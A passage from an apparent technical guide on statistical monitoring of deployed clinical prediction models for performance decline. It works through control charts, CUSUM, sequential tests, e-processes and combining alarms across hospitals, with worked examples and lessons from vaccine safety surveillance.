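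A position inside the funnel is weak evidence that a site is performing as it should. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. They looked only at units and years inside the narrower 95% limits and still found lasting differences. For two patients with the same predicted risk at two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13% higher at the worse unit. Some units stayed near the upper limit year after year without crossing it.

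A funnel plot also doesn't show whether a site's performance has changed. If hospital B's miss rate doubled from 12% to 24%, its point would move from below the network average to slightly above it, well inside the limits for 100 cases. A network therefore needs control charts to find sites where the model has got worse, as well as funnel plots to find sites where it works badly.

### Shewhart and EWMA charts

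All performance varies somewhat from month to month. Quality engineers call this common-cause variation, and call an unexpected change in the system special-cause variation. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend control charts to tell the two apart, since hospitals already use them for other kinds of quality control.

The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, looks at one result at a time. It raises an alarm if the latest miss rate is above

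p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n),

where p₀ is the baseline and n is the number of cases that month. For a hospital with a baseline of 20% and 100 cases a month, the limit is 32%. About one normal month in 650 exceeds it. If the miss rate jumps to 40%, the first full month will exceed the limit about 94% of the time. But if the rate rises only to 26%, just one month in 14 will do so, because the chart ignores the fact that earlier months were also rather high. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that a Shewhart chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but does less well if what matters is the average delay.

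An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps some memory of the past. Each month the new plotted value is

z = λ × this month's rate + (1 − λ) × last month's z.

With λ = 0.2, the latest month gets a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. Averaging reduces the noise, so the limit of three standard deviations above the baseline falls from 32% to 24%. If the miss rate rises to 26% and stays there, the expected value of z crosses the limit in the fifth month. An EWMA is good at catching small, lasting changes like this, and a lower λ suits smaller changes. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, found the same pattern when they added this kind of smoothing to another test, though the choice of λ made only a modest difference.

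### CUSUM charts

A CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, adds up evidence of decline and resets at zero. It is most efficient against a sudden, lasting change of a size chosen in advance. Suppose a hospital wants to catch a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%. For every patient with the condition, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate:

- a miss adds ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.693;
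- a detected case adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = −0.288, so it subtracts 0.288.

If the total would fall below zero, it is set to zero. Without this rule, a long run of good results would push the total far below zero, and the chart would take longer to detect a new decline. At a miss rate of 20%, the total tends to fall by an average of 0.09 per case, so it stays near zero. At 40%, it rises by an average of about 0.105 per case.

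The hospital can update the chart itself after every confirmed case, while a coordinator who receives only monthly counts can do so once a month. In the following invented series for one hospital's kidney patients, the model misses 40% of them from month 4 onward.

| Month | Missed, of 10 | Change | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
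| 5 | 5 | +2.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 4 | +1.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | +1.0 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 5 | +2.0 | 7.3 |

With a threshold of 6.9, the chart raises an alarm in month 9. A Shewhart chart would not have raised one, because its limit for ten patients is six misses in a month.

The threshold determines both how often false alarms occur and how long a real decline goes unnoticed. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a real change and the alarm. Flynn and Yoo (2019) show in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* that a CUSUM of this type with threshold h has an average run length of at least eʰ. A threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases before a false alarm.

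To a first approximation, the delay is the threshold divided by the average climb per case after the change:

6.9 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 66 cases.

That is 20 days for a hospital with 100 cases a month, but over six months for a subgroup with 10. Any wait for labels adds to this. The approximation ignores the resets to zero and how far the last case overshoots the threshold. Flynn and Yoo also give an upper limit on the average delay that holds even if the change comes at the worst possible moment. In this example, the limit is about 84 cases.

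If the rates before and after the change are known, no other chart can do much better than a CUSUM by these criteria. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms must be rare, a CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible for a given average run length. Xie and colleagues report that later work proved a slightly modified CUSUM exactly optimal.

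The guarantee of 1,000 cases is very cautious. A closer approximation, which allows for the resets and the overshoot, gives an average run length of roughly 16,000 cases, or more than 13 years at one hospital. Lowering the threshold to about 4.2 would reduce the average to around 1,000 cases and cut the delay from 66 cases to about 40. That might suit a single hospital, but ten hospitals would then have about one false alarm a month between them, compared with one every 16 months at the higher threshold. A hospital can find a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of series without drift.

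False alarms come at random, so even with an average run length of 1,000 cases, about one chart in ten would have a false alarm within the first 100 cases.

### Charts on the wrong patients

A CUSUM can't make up for a poor choice of patients. Suppose the model starts to miss 40% of the kidney patients at one hospital, who are a tenth of its patients with the condition. Among all patients, the miss rate rises from 20% to 22%. The average change per case is then

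0.22 × 0.693 − 0.78 × 0.288 ≈ −0.07.

At a miss rate of 22%, the chart still drifts downwards, because it climbs on average only if the rate is above 29%. An alarm therefore requires an unlucky run of misses, and the average wait for one would be roughly 5,000 cases, or about four years. Accumulating more data doesn't help, because the chart keeps resetting to zero.

If the hospital designed the chart to catch a rise to 22%, the first-order delay would be about 5,700 cases, or nearly five years, because each case provides so little evidence of such a small change. A chart of the kidney patients alone would take six to seven months. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) likewise uses a CUSUM to track how a model's sensitivity changes when a subgroup's share of the patients changes.

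A wrong baseline can also cause false alarms or hide real changes. At hospital A, where the true miss rate has always been 28%, a chart designed to detect a rise from 20% to 40% would raise a false alarm about every four months. At hospital B, the same chart would keep drifting downwards even after the miss rate had doubled from 12% to 24%. With B's own baseline of 12%, the chart would detect the change after about 126 cases, or five to six weeks.

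A baseline from 100 cases is often wrong by 4 percentage points, which is enough to change how the chart performs. If a hospital's true miss rate is 20% but it sets the baseline at 16% and designs the chart to catch a doubling, the average run length before a false alarm falls from roughly 16,000 cases to about 1,500. If it sets the baseline at 24%, the delay in detecting a rise to 40% grows from 66 cases to 139. A year of data, or 1,200 cases, cuts the typical error to just over one point. A subgroup with 10 cases a month would need ten years to collect that many, which is another reason to use shrinkage.

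*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) found that errors of this kind still had a substantial effect with 1,000 baseline observations. Choosing a threshold that gives the right average run length across all possible baselines doesn't solve the problem, because a few charts with baselines that are too high almost never raise an alarm and pull up the average, while others raise far too many alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) gives the same warning about factories.

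Gandy and Kvaløy resample the baseline data many times to see how much the required threshold varies, then add a safety margin. The hospital can then be, say, 90% sure that its chart has at least the intended average run length. In their simulations, the margin increased the detection delay only modestly. Each hospital can do the calculation locally because it uses only that hospital's data.

A hospital without a baseline can use the method of Ross and colleagues. After each case, the method splits the record at every possible point and tests whether misses are more common after the split than before it. When they set the method to give a false alarm every 500 cases on average, it gave one every 512 cases at a miss rate of 20%. It performed about as well as a CUSUM that had the correct rates before and after the change. However, it can only detect a change that occurs after monitoring begins,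 and it needs enough cases before the change for a comparison.

### Allowing for different patients

The chart so far assumes that every patient with the condition has the same chance of being missed. If some cases are harder to spot, a hospital's chart will rise when it starts to treat more of them, even though the model is no worse. A risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each patient an individual expected probability of being missed and tests whether the odds have changed. For example, if a miss has an expected probability of 30%, doubling the odds raises it to 46%. A miss then adds ln(0.46 ÷ 0.30) = 0.43, and a detected case subtracts 0.26. The more likely a miss was at baseline, the less it adds. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes free software for charts of this type, which hospitals have long used to monitor deaths and complications.

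The same approach can monitor calibration. Franck and colleagues use the model's predicted risk as the expected probability and test whether outcomes still match it. Their chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it for a commercial model whose workings are secret.

FAMOS, the monitoring service that Newton's Tree piloted in Leeds and Glasgow, includes risk-adjusted charts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that the service used each patient's age and sex to predict how often the chest X-ray software would report a finding, such as an enlarged aorta, and then tested whether the odds had doubled or halved. It set each threshold using 5,000 simulated series to keep the chance of a false alarm during the study at about 5%. Among 898 X-rays at one site, the charts signalled a change in three findings for one product and one finding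 for the other.

Some or all of these may have been false alarms, since each product had many findings, with two charts per finding. The second site had nothing to analyse because the system had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. A baseline and the counts behind a chart contain little personal information, and hospitals should keep them for as long as they use the model.

### A year of charts in Amsterdam

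*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) used control charts to monitor a model in a working hospital. The model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that doctors can skip the test for patients at low risk. It ran in the background at Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022. The study covered 3,035 emergency visits in which staff took a blood culture, so every patient had a culture result to use as a label. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the model couldn't influence the labels.

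Each month, the researchers calculated the AUC and two other performance measures. They plotted these on an individuals chart, a type of Shewhart chart with limits based on how much results usually change from month to month. A second chart tracked these changes. They also charted features of the patient population, such as the share admitted to hospital.

The AUC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier tests of the model, and no performance measure crossed its control limits. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell over the year and did cross its limits. Schinkel and colleagues suggest that it fell because patients were less severely ill as the pandemic eased. They conclude that the model was robust and did not need recalibration.

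The charts support a weaker conclusion. An average month had about 250 visits and only 34 positive cultures, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Since even 0.68 was within the limits, a drop from 0.78 to 0.70 could have passed as ordinary variation. The limits also came from the same 12 months being checked, so a slow decline would have lowered the average against which the hospital compared the later months. Limits from an earlier period would have been a better test.

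The third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. It was steady at 0.10, which Schinkel and colleagues take as a sign of good calibration. But because 13.4% of cultures were positive, giving every patient a predicted risk of 13.4% would have scored 0.116. The model's score could therefore rise only slightly before the model was no better than a constant guess. A chart of actual against expected positive cultures would have checked calibration more directly.

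## Sequential tests for repeated looks at the data

A hospital that tests its model's performance every month has twelve chances a year to mistake an unlucky run of cases for a decline. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but only if the hospital runs it once, on a number of cases chosen beforehand. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly the false alarm rate grows with repeated tests on accumulating data.

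| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

Ten separate tests on fresh data would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Ten looks at the accumulating data give only 19%, because each look includes all the cases from earlier looks and so the results tend to agree. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

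A stricter significance level at each look can control the overall false-positive rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks brings that rate back to 5%. But this requires knowing the number of looks in advance, and a hospital may use a model for years. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried corrections that work for any number of looks. When they halved the error allowance at every look, the margin of error stopped shrinking even though data kept arriving.

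### An agreed floor or an unknown change

A sequential test allows for repeated looks at accumulating data. It checks a fixed claim, such as that sensitivity is at least the agreed minimum of 80% (a miss rate of at most 20%). If the claim is true, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is no more than a limit the hospital chooses, such as 5%. A control chart instead looks for a change that may begin at any time, and it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes.

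A test against a fixed limit and a chart based on a hospital's own past can give different results. At hospital A, where the model has always missed 28% of patients, the model would fail a test of the 20% limit, but the chart would not raise an alarm. If hospital B's miss rate rose from 12% to 18%, its chart should eventually raise an alarm, but the model would still be within the limit. A hospital needs the test to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and the chart to find out whether something has gone wrong.

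### Wald's test and its successor

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) came into use during the Second World War to check factory production quality. It compares two rates, here an acceptable miss rate of 20% and a suspected one of 40%. It weights each result as the CUSUM does, but multiplies a running ratio instead of adding logarithms, and it never resets. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 2, and each detected case multiplies it by 0.75.

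The test stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of overlooking a rate of 40%, the limits are approximately

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105.

The hospital raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio rises above 18 and concludes that the miss rate is acceptable if the ratio falls below 0.105. The test takes about 22 or 23 cases on average if the true miss rate is one of the two being compared. It always stops eventually even if the true rate lies between them, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns, incorrectly, that it may never stop. In this example, the highest average is about 33 cases, at a miss rate of about 29%.

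The choice of suspected rate causes more trouble. Suppose the model misses 100 of 400 patients, or 25%. A test of 20% against 25% gives a ratio of 19 and raises an alarm. A test of 20% against 40% gives a ratio far below the lower limit, because 25% is closer to 20% than to 40%, so the hospital would conclude nothing was wrong.

This happened in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network through which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans monitor vaccines. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts how the network tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling, and got opposite answers. (Davis first reports that the test for a doubling was the one that signalled, but the explanation that follows only works the other way round.)

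The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which replaces the suspected rate with the rate that fits the data best. If the model has missed m of n patients, and that share is above 20%, the logarithm of the ratio is

m × ln(observed rate ÷ 0.2) + (n − m) × ln((1 − observed rate) ÷ 0.8).

If the observed rate is 20% or less, the result is zero. It is 2.95 for 100 misses in 400 cases and 3.14 for 12 in 30, so the same test can detect a small, long-lasting excess and a large, recent one.

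Choosing the suspected rate after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so Wald's limits no longer apply. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) find the right limit by simulation in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They generate, for example, a million series in which nothing is wrong, record the highest value each series reaches, and set the limit so that at most 5% of the series exceed it. This requires fixing the number of looks and the expected number of events at each one.

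### Spending a false-alarm allowance

An alpha spending plan sets how much of alpha, the permitted chance of a false alarm, a test may use at each look. Suppose a hospital will check its kidney patients after 10 cases and again after 20, and splits an alpha of 5% equally between the two looks. At a miss rate of 20%, the probability of five or more misses in the first 10 cases is 3.3%, which exceeds the 2.5% allowed. The probability of six or more is 0.6%, so the first limit is six misses, and the unused alpha carries over to the second look. The second limit is eight misses in all 20 cases, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to 3.4%. A limit of seven would raise it above 5%.

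Using more of the allowed false-positive probability at the start finds large problems sooner but leaves less for detecting small ones. The Sentinel Initiative's *Monitoring of Safety and Effectiveness of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2023), a draft protocol for the FDA's drug-safety network, recommends a plan that minimises the expected time to a true signal. Its examples assume that, if the new drug is safe, patients on either of the two drugs are equally likely to have the adverse event. For a 90% chance of detecting a real increase in risk, the examples give these total numbers of events across both groups.

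| True risk compared with the other drug | Expected events before a signal | Events at which the test ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 | 232 |
| 2 times | 41 | 97 |
| 3 times | 18 | 43 |

In the plan for a tripled risk, the test cannot raise an alarm before the tenth event, however one-sided the first nine are.

A test with a fixed end works better for a trial of a new drug than for monitoring a model that a hospital may use indefinitely. The hospital can start a new test each year, but each test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

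### A running bet against the model

An e-process avoids the need for an end date. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if nothing is wrong, and an e-process is a running version that remains valid whenever the hospital chooses to stop and look. One way to understand it is as a series of bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 20%. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and doubles it after each miss, but keeps only three quarters of it after each detected case. If the true miss rate is exactly 20%, the stake on average neither grows nor shrinks, because

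0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

If the miss rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average, so the hospital can expect to profit only if the claim is false. A large stake is therefore evidence against the claim.

The hospital raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains Ville's inequality, which guarantees that if the claim is true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Four misses in 10 cases give a stake of 2⁴ × 0.75⁶ = 2.8, which is weak evidence. If the same pattern continues, the stake is 8.1 after 20 cases and 23 after 30, so the alarm comes by the 30th case, or within three months at 10 kidney patients a month.

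These are the same multipliers as in Wald's test, but this test has no lower limit, so the hospital never has to declare the model acceptable and stop. It can check the results after every case or once a quarter, and can extend monitoring because the results look worrying, without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee depends on placing each bet before seeing the outcome. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) points out that multiplying a sequence of e-values produces an e-process if each is valid given everything that came before, though the sequence itself is not necessarily an e-process.

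The bet in this example assumes a large decline. If the true miss rate were 25%, the stake would tend to shrink by about 4% a case, and the hospital would probably never get an alarm. With a smaller bet, which multiplies the stake by 1.25 after a miss and by 0.9375 after a detected case, the stake would grow slowly at that miss rate. The hospital can put half its initial stake on each bet and add up the results, and the total is still a valid e-process. It can also adjust the next bet to the miss rate so far.

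The limit of 20 is stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate requires, partly because the stake can jump from below 20 to well above it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses how much further the real false-alarm rate falls below 5% when monitoring has an end date. A hospital that commits to an end date could use a lower limit and detect a decline a little sooner.

| Method | What the hospital must fix in advance |
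|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The acceptable rate, alpha, the number of cases and a single look |
| Wald's test | The acceptable rate, the suspected rate and both error rates |
| MaxSPRT | The acceptable rate, alpha, the maximum length and the pattern of looks |
| Alpha spending | The acceptable rate, alpha, the spending plan and usually the maximum length |
| E-process | The acceptable rate, alpha and a rule for placing the next bet |

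An e-process has a serious weakness as a drift detector, because good performance shrinks the stake and so delays a later alarm. If the miss rate is 40% from the first day, the alarm comes after about 29 cases on average. If the model first works normally for 100 cases, the stake typically falls to about 0.0001, and the alarm comes about 116 cases after the decline begins. If the model works normally for a year, or 1,200 cases, the alarm would come nearly 11 months after the decline begins.

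Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general remedy, which is to start a separate test, or bet, at every time point and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least one divided by the false-alarm rate of each test. A rate of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases, so the hospital needs a much higher limit on each stake. A limit of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases, the same as a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9. The two are the same chart, because the CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest stake. Statisticians call running measures of this kind e-detectors.

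### Tracking a model's error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for deployed models in general. It works with any error measure with a fixed range, such as the share of wrong predictions. Unlike the bet above, it also allows for uncertainty in the baseline.

Suppose a hospital recorded a miss rate of 20% in 1,000 baseline cases. It calculates an upper limit for the true baseline rate. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 cases gave a margin of around 2.5 percentage points, so the limit might be 22.5%. The hospital then adds a tolerance for declines too small to matter, say 5 points, to get 27.5%. As new outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower limit for the current miss rate and raises an alarm when that lower limit exceeds 27.5%. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If each of the two limits has at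 most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.

The tolerance makes the test ignore harmless changes in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with a model that reads handwritten digits, which they blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the model's error rate by more than the tolerance, although they looked the least altered to people. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest of three levels consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance.

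The guarantee holds even if the data keep changing, provided the outcomes are independent of each other. But the test then applies to the average error since monitoring began. If a model misses 20% of cases for a year at a hospital with 100 cases a month, and then starts missing 40%, the average takes another four months to rise above 25%. Detection takes longer still because the test must also allow for chance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead looks for a change at an unknown time, and its method detects larger increases in error sooner on average.

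The test also needs true labels, though they can arrive late and in batches. Zhang and colleagues based their method for scarce labels on this test and kept its guarantee. MAPIE, a free software package, includes the original test, so a hospital could run it locally without programming it from scratch.

### The case for formal tests in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor clinical models with tests whose error rates they can state, rather than with occasional manual checks. The paper proposes one test that compares current performance with the level before deployment, allowing for a tolerable decline, and another that compares it with a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues prefer such tests to models that continually retrain themselves, partly because constant updates can hide a loss of accuracy and make it hard to establish which version caused an error.

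Dolin and colleagues argue convincingly for stated error rates, but the tests they list don't fully provide them. Nearly all are standard two-sample comparisons, such as the t-test, and a hospital that ran one every month would have the problem of repeated looks. The paper mentions sequential methods but doesn't build its proposal on them.

They also describe the comparison with earlier performance as useful for showing that a model still works, but the test assumes this from the start, and a small hospital may get no alarm simply because it has too few cases. To show that the miss rate is below 25%, a hospital has to test and reject the hypothesis that the rate is 25% or more.

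Dolin and colleagues describe several open problems. Labels are scarce, and substitutes such as billing codes can become less reliable over time. Tests lose power when they compare many patient characteristics at once. Label shift and concept drift are hard to tell apart when they happen together, and slow declines within a subgroup are hard to detect. Sequential methods help detect these slow declines because they accumulate evidence, but they can't supply the missing labels.

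### Lessons from vaccine surveillance

Vaccine and drug safety networks have used sequential tests on distributed records for about twenty years. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, showed why detecting harm quickly mattered. American infants began receiving it in late 1998, and over 500,000 had received at least one dose by the time the manufacturer withdrew it the following year. According to Davis, the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, was more than 20 times higher in the roughly two weeks after vaccination.

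The Vaccine Safety Datalink built its weekly monitoring in response to this and to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx. Each health plan runs the same program on its own records and returns a small table with the number of people vaccinated that week and the number who had each adverse event, by age and sex. Davis recalls that researchers kept asking for more variables, and that the network had to turn them down so that weekly reporting stayed practical.

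In one of its first trials, on past data, the system gave the wrong result when its designers compared two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. From earlier research, they expected more seizures after the older vaccine, which contained whole whooping-cough bacteria, than after the newer one, but the data showed the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed sharply over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. The expected result appeared only after the designers adjusted for these trends.

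Suppose the older vaccine causes 10 seizures per 10,000 children and the newer one causes 5, but the plans recorded only 40% of seizures when the older vaccine was in use and all of them later. The recorded rates would be 4 and 5 per 10,000, so the newer vaccine would look worse even though it causes half as many seizures. A sequential test limits false alarms due to chance, but it doesn't correct for a change in recording, so more data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Similarly, a model's performance can appear to decline when a hospital starts to look harder for missed cases.

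The system later found that children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox were about twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the increased risk, and the CDC began recommending separate injections for the first dose in young children.

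The lack of a signal was also useful in 2005, when doctors reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. The network's data showed no increase, and vaccination continued. But few people in the network had received the vaccine by then, and Davis acknowledges that a definitive answer required a much larger study.

Some early signals fade as monitoring continues. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 such studies by researchers at Pfizer, gives the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, for which early monitoring found a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome that did not persist. The review suggests that early signals can be misleading because the first people to get a vaccine are often at higher risk, and because publicity leads to more reports. A fading signal doesn't prove that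 there was never any risk, though, since the people vaccinated later were different. Only six of the 18 studies followed up their signals with a more rigorous analysis.

The FDA's Sentinel System works in a similar way but checks for new signals each time its data partners refresh their records. Before using a refresh, the Sentinel Initiative runs automatic checks for missing or inconsistent data, and then its staff compare the results with those of the previous refresh. This comparison is the check most likely to catch a change in recording like the one that distorted the seizure data.

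### Calibration against negative controls

Researchers can estimate how much such errors distort their results by using negative controls, which are pairs of an exposure and an outcome that they believe are not causally linked. Schuemie and colleagues chose 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe and hepatitis C. If the analysis finds an increased risk for many of them, something is wrong with the data or the method.

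They tested two methods on American electronic health records. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, and its errors varied widely and tended to make the vaccine look harmful. The other compared each person's risk in the 28 days after vaccination with their risk at other times, and had much smaller errors. The first method's errors matter because 14 of the 18 studies in the review by Gandhi and colleagues used historical comparisons.

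Calibration builds these errors into the test. Schuemie and colleagues estimate the average error μ across the negative controls and its standard deviation σ. Then they replace the usual test statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error s, with

(estimate − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²).

Suppose a study estimates that a vaccine raises a risk by 50%. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is 0.405 with a standard error of 0.15, so the usual statistic is 2.7, which looks like strong evidence. If the negative controls have an average error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the calibrated statistic is only 0.9, which is little evidence. Even with unlimited data it would rise only to about 1.0, because a larger sample reduces the standard error s but not the standard deviation σ of the negative controls' errors.

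Schuemie and colleagues also calibrate the MaxSPRT limit for repeated looks. In their data, correcting for systematic error made more difference than correcting for repeated looks, so sequential statistics shouldn't take all the effort. The size of the difference depends on the method and the data, though. The real-data example included no outcomes that the vaccine was known to cause, so it can't show how many true signals the correction would delay or hide.

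The approach assumes that the error for the outcome of interest comes from the same distribution as the errors for the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption "a leap of faith", but argue that assuming no error is a bigger leap.

A hospital network could adapt the idea to its models, for example by having each hospital track how often staff record several dozen diagnoses unrelated to the model. If many of these rates jump in the same month as the miss rate, a change in recording is a more likely cause than a decline in the model. This would take little extra work, but it is unlikely to reveal a change that affects only how staff record the outcome the model predicts.

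### When past data change

Sequential tests assume that the data from earlier looks stay the same, but routine health records often change because insurers correct claims, doctors revise diagnoses and some records arrive late. Waiting reduces the problem, and Gandhi and colleagues report that studies often wait until the data are at least 90% complete, which took 12 weeks in some Vaccine Safety Datalink studies.

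Sentinel's draft protocol cuts off each site's data after the latest month that has at least 80% as many records as the month before. In its example, April just qualifies, with 9,200 records after 11,500 in March, but May has 500 and does not. This rule catches a sudden drop, but if each month were 15% less complete than the last, every month would pass. The protocol also recommends freezing the data from earlier looks, which satisfies the assumption of the test but keeps any errors in those data.

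Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, show how much a single data correction can matter. They imagine four adverse events after vaccination, each with a one-in-three chance of falling in the period of suspected risk if the vaccine is safe. At the first look, all four fall in that period, which has a probability of 1.2%, so the test raises an alarm. A correction then shows that one event happened after that period. The probability of three or more of the four falling in the period is 11%, more than twice the 5% chance of a false alarm allowed for the whole study.

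They propose deciding in advance how many such errors to tolerate and raising the limits accordingly. They simulated a test in which the vaccinated and comparison groups would have equal numbers of events if the vaccine were safe. The errors in the table are events wrongly counted in the vaccinated group, minus any wrongly counted in the comparison group.

| Actual errors | False alarms with no allowance for errors | False alarms when the allowance matches |
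|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 4.1% |

Three uncorrected errors therefore raised the false-alarm rate about as much as ten unadjusted looks. Allowing for errors delays detection. When the risk had doubled and there were no errors, the test needed 53 events on average with no allowance and 78 with an allowance for three errors.

Silva and Maro also applied the method to real data from nine sites, about a known harm. At the first look, 16 of 20 events were in the treated group, exactly enough for an alarm. Several months later, one event in the comparison group had disappeared from the records. That correction made the evidence of harm slightly stronger, so the original alarm was right. If the method had allowed for one error, the limit would have been 17, and the alarm could not have come until a later look.

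The suggestion that an allowance of two errors is enough when about 10% of events change is based on a single simulated series. Events in that series were equally likely to move in either direction, so most of the errors cancelled out. A coding fault that always moves events the same way could use up the allowance quickly. It is safer for each site to save a copy of the same months at every refresh and count how many events have changed, which Silva and Maro also recommend.

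The same reasoning applies to an e-process for a model. Twelve misses in 30 cases bring the stake to 23, which is above the limit of 20 and raises an alarm. If a later review finds that the model had flagged one of the 12 patients after all, the stake falls to 8.7. Raising the limit to 53 would protect the hospital against one such correction, but a true alarm would then take about nine more cases. That would delay the alarm by three days for a hospital with 100 cases a month, and by nearly a month for one of its subgroups.

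## Combining the sites' evidence into one alarm

The coordinator still has to decide when the ten hospitals' charts together justify an alarm. Engineers studied this problem for sensor networks, where sending every reading to a central computer would drain the batteries. In decentralised change detection, each sensor runs its own chart and sends only a running statistic or an occasional signal. Hospitals can use the same rules to protect privacy.

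Suppose each hospital runs the CUSUM that tests for a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%. A round is complete when every hospital has added one patient with the condition, so there are 100 rounds a month. The coordinator wants an average of at least 1,000 rounds, or ten months, between false alarms across the whole network.

### Any hospital, every hospital or the sum

The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as any hospital's chart crosses its limit. Each hospital sends only one message, when its own chart crosses. Ten charts have ten chances of a false alarm, so the limit has to rise from ln 1,000 = 6.9 to ln 10,000 = 9.2. This lengthens the delay from about 66 cases to about 88, which adds about a week.

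Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008), in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, proved that this price is small. When false alarms are rare, the rule is slower than the best possible one, even one that uses all the raw data, by at most

ln(number of sites) ÷ average evidence per case after the change.

For ten hospitals, that is 2.3 ÷ 0.105 = 22 cases. The proof assumes independent sites and idealised continuous data. Hadjiliadis and colleagues conclude that the rule loses nothing when judged by the worst case, in which only one site changes. But if the miss rate doubles at all ten hospitals, the rule makes no use of the rise in the other nine charts.

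At the other extreme, the coordinator can wait until all ten charts are above a limit at once. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2014) describe this rule, which Yajun Mei analysed in 2005, in *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System*. Each hospital sends a 1 whenever its chart is above the limit. The limit can be very low because ten charts are rarely all above it by chance. With a limit of 0.69, which a single miss is enough to reach, a healthy hospital's chart is above the limit at most half the time, so ten independent charts are all above it at most 1/1,024 of the time.

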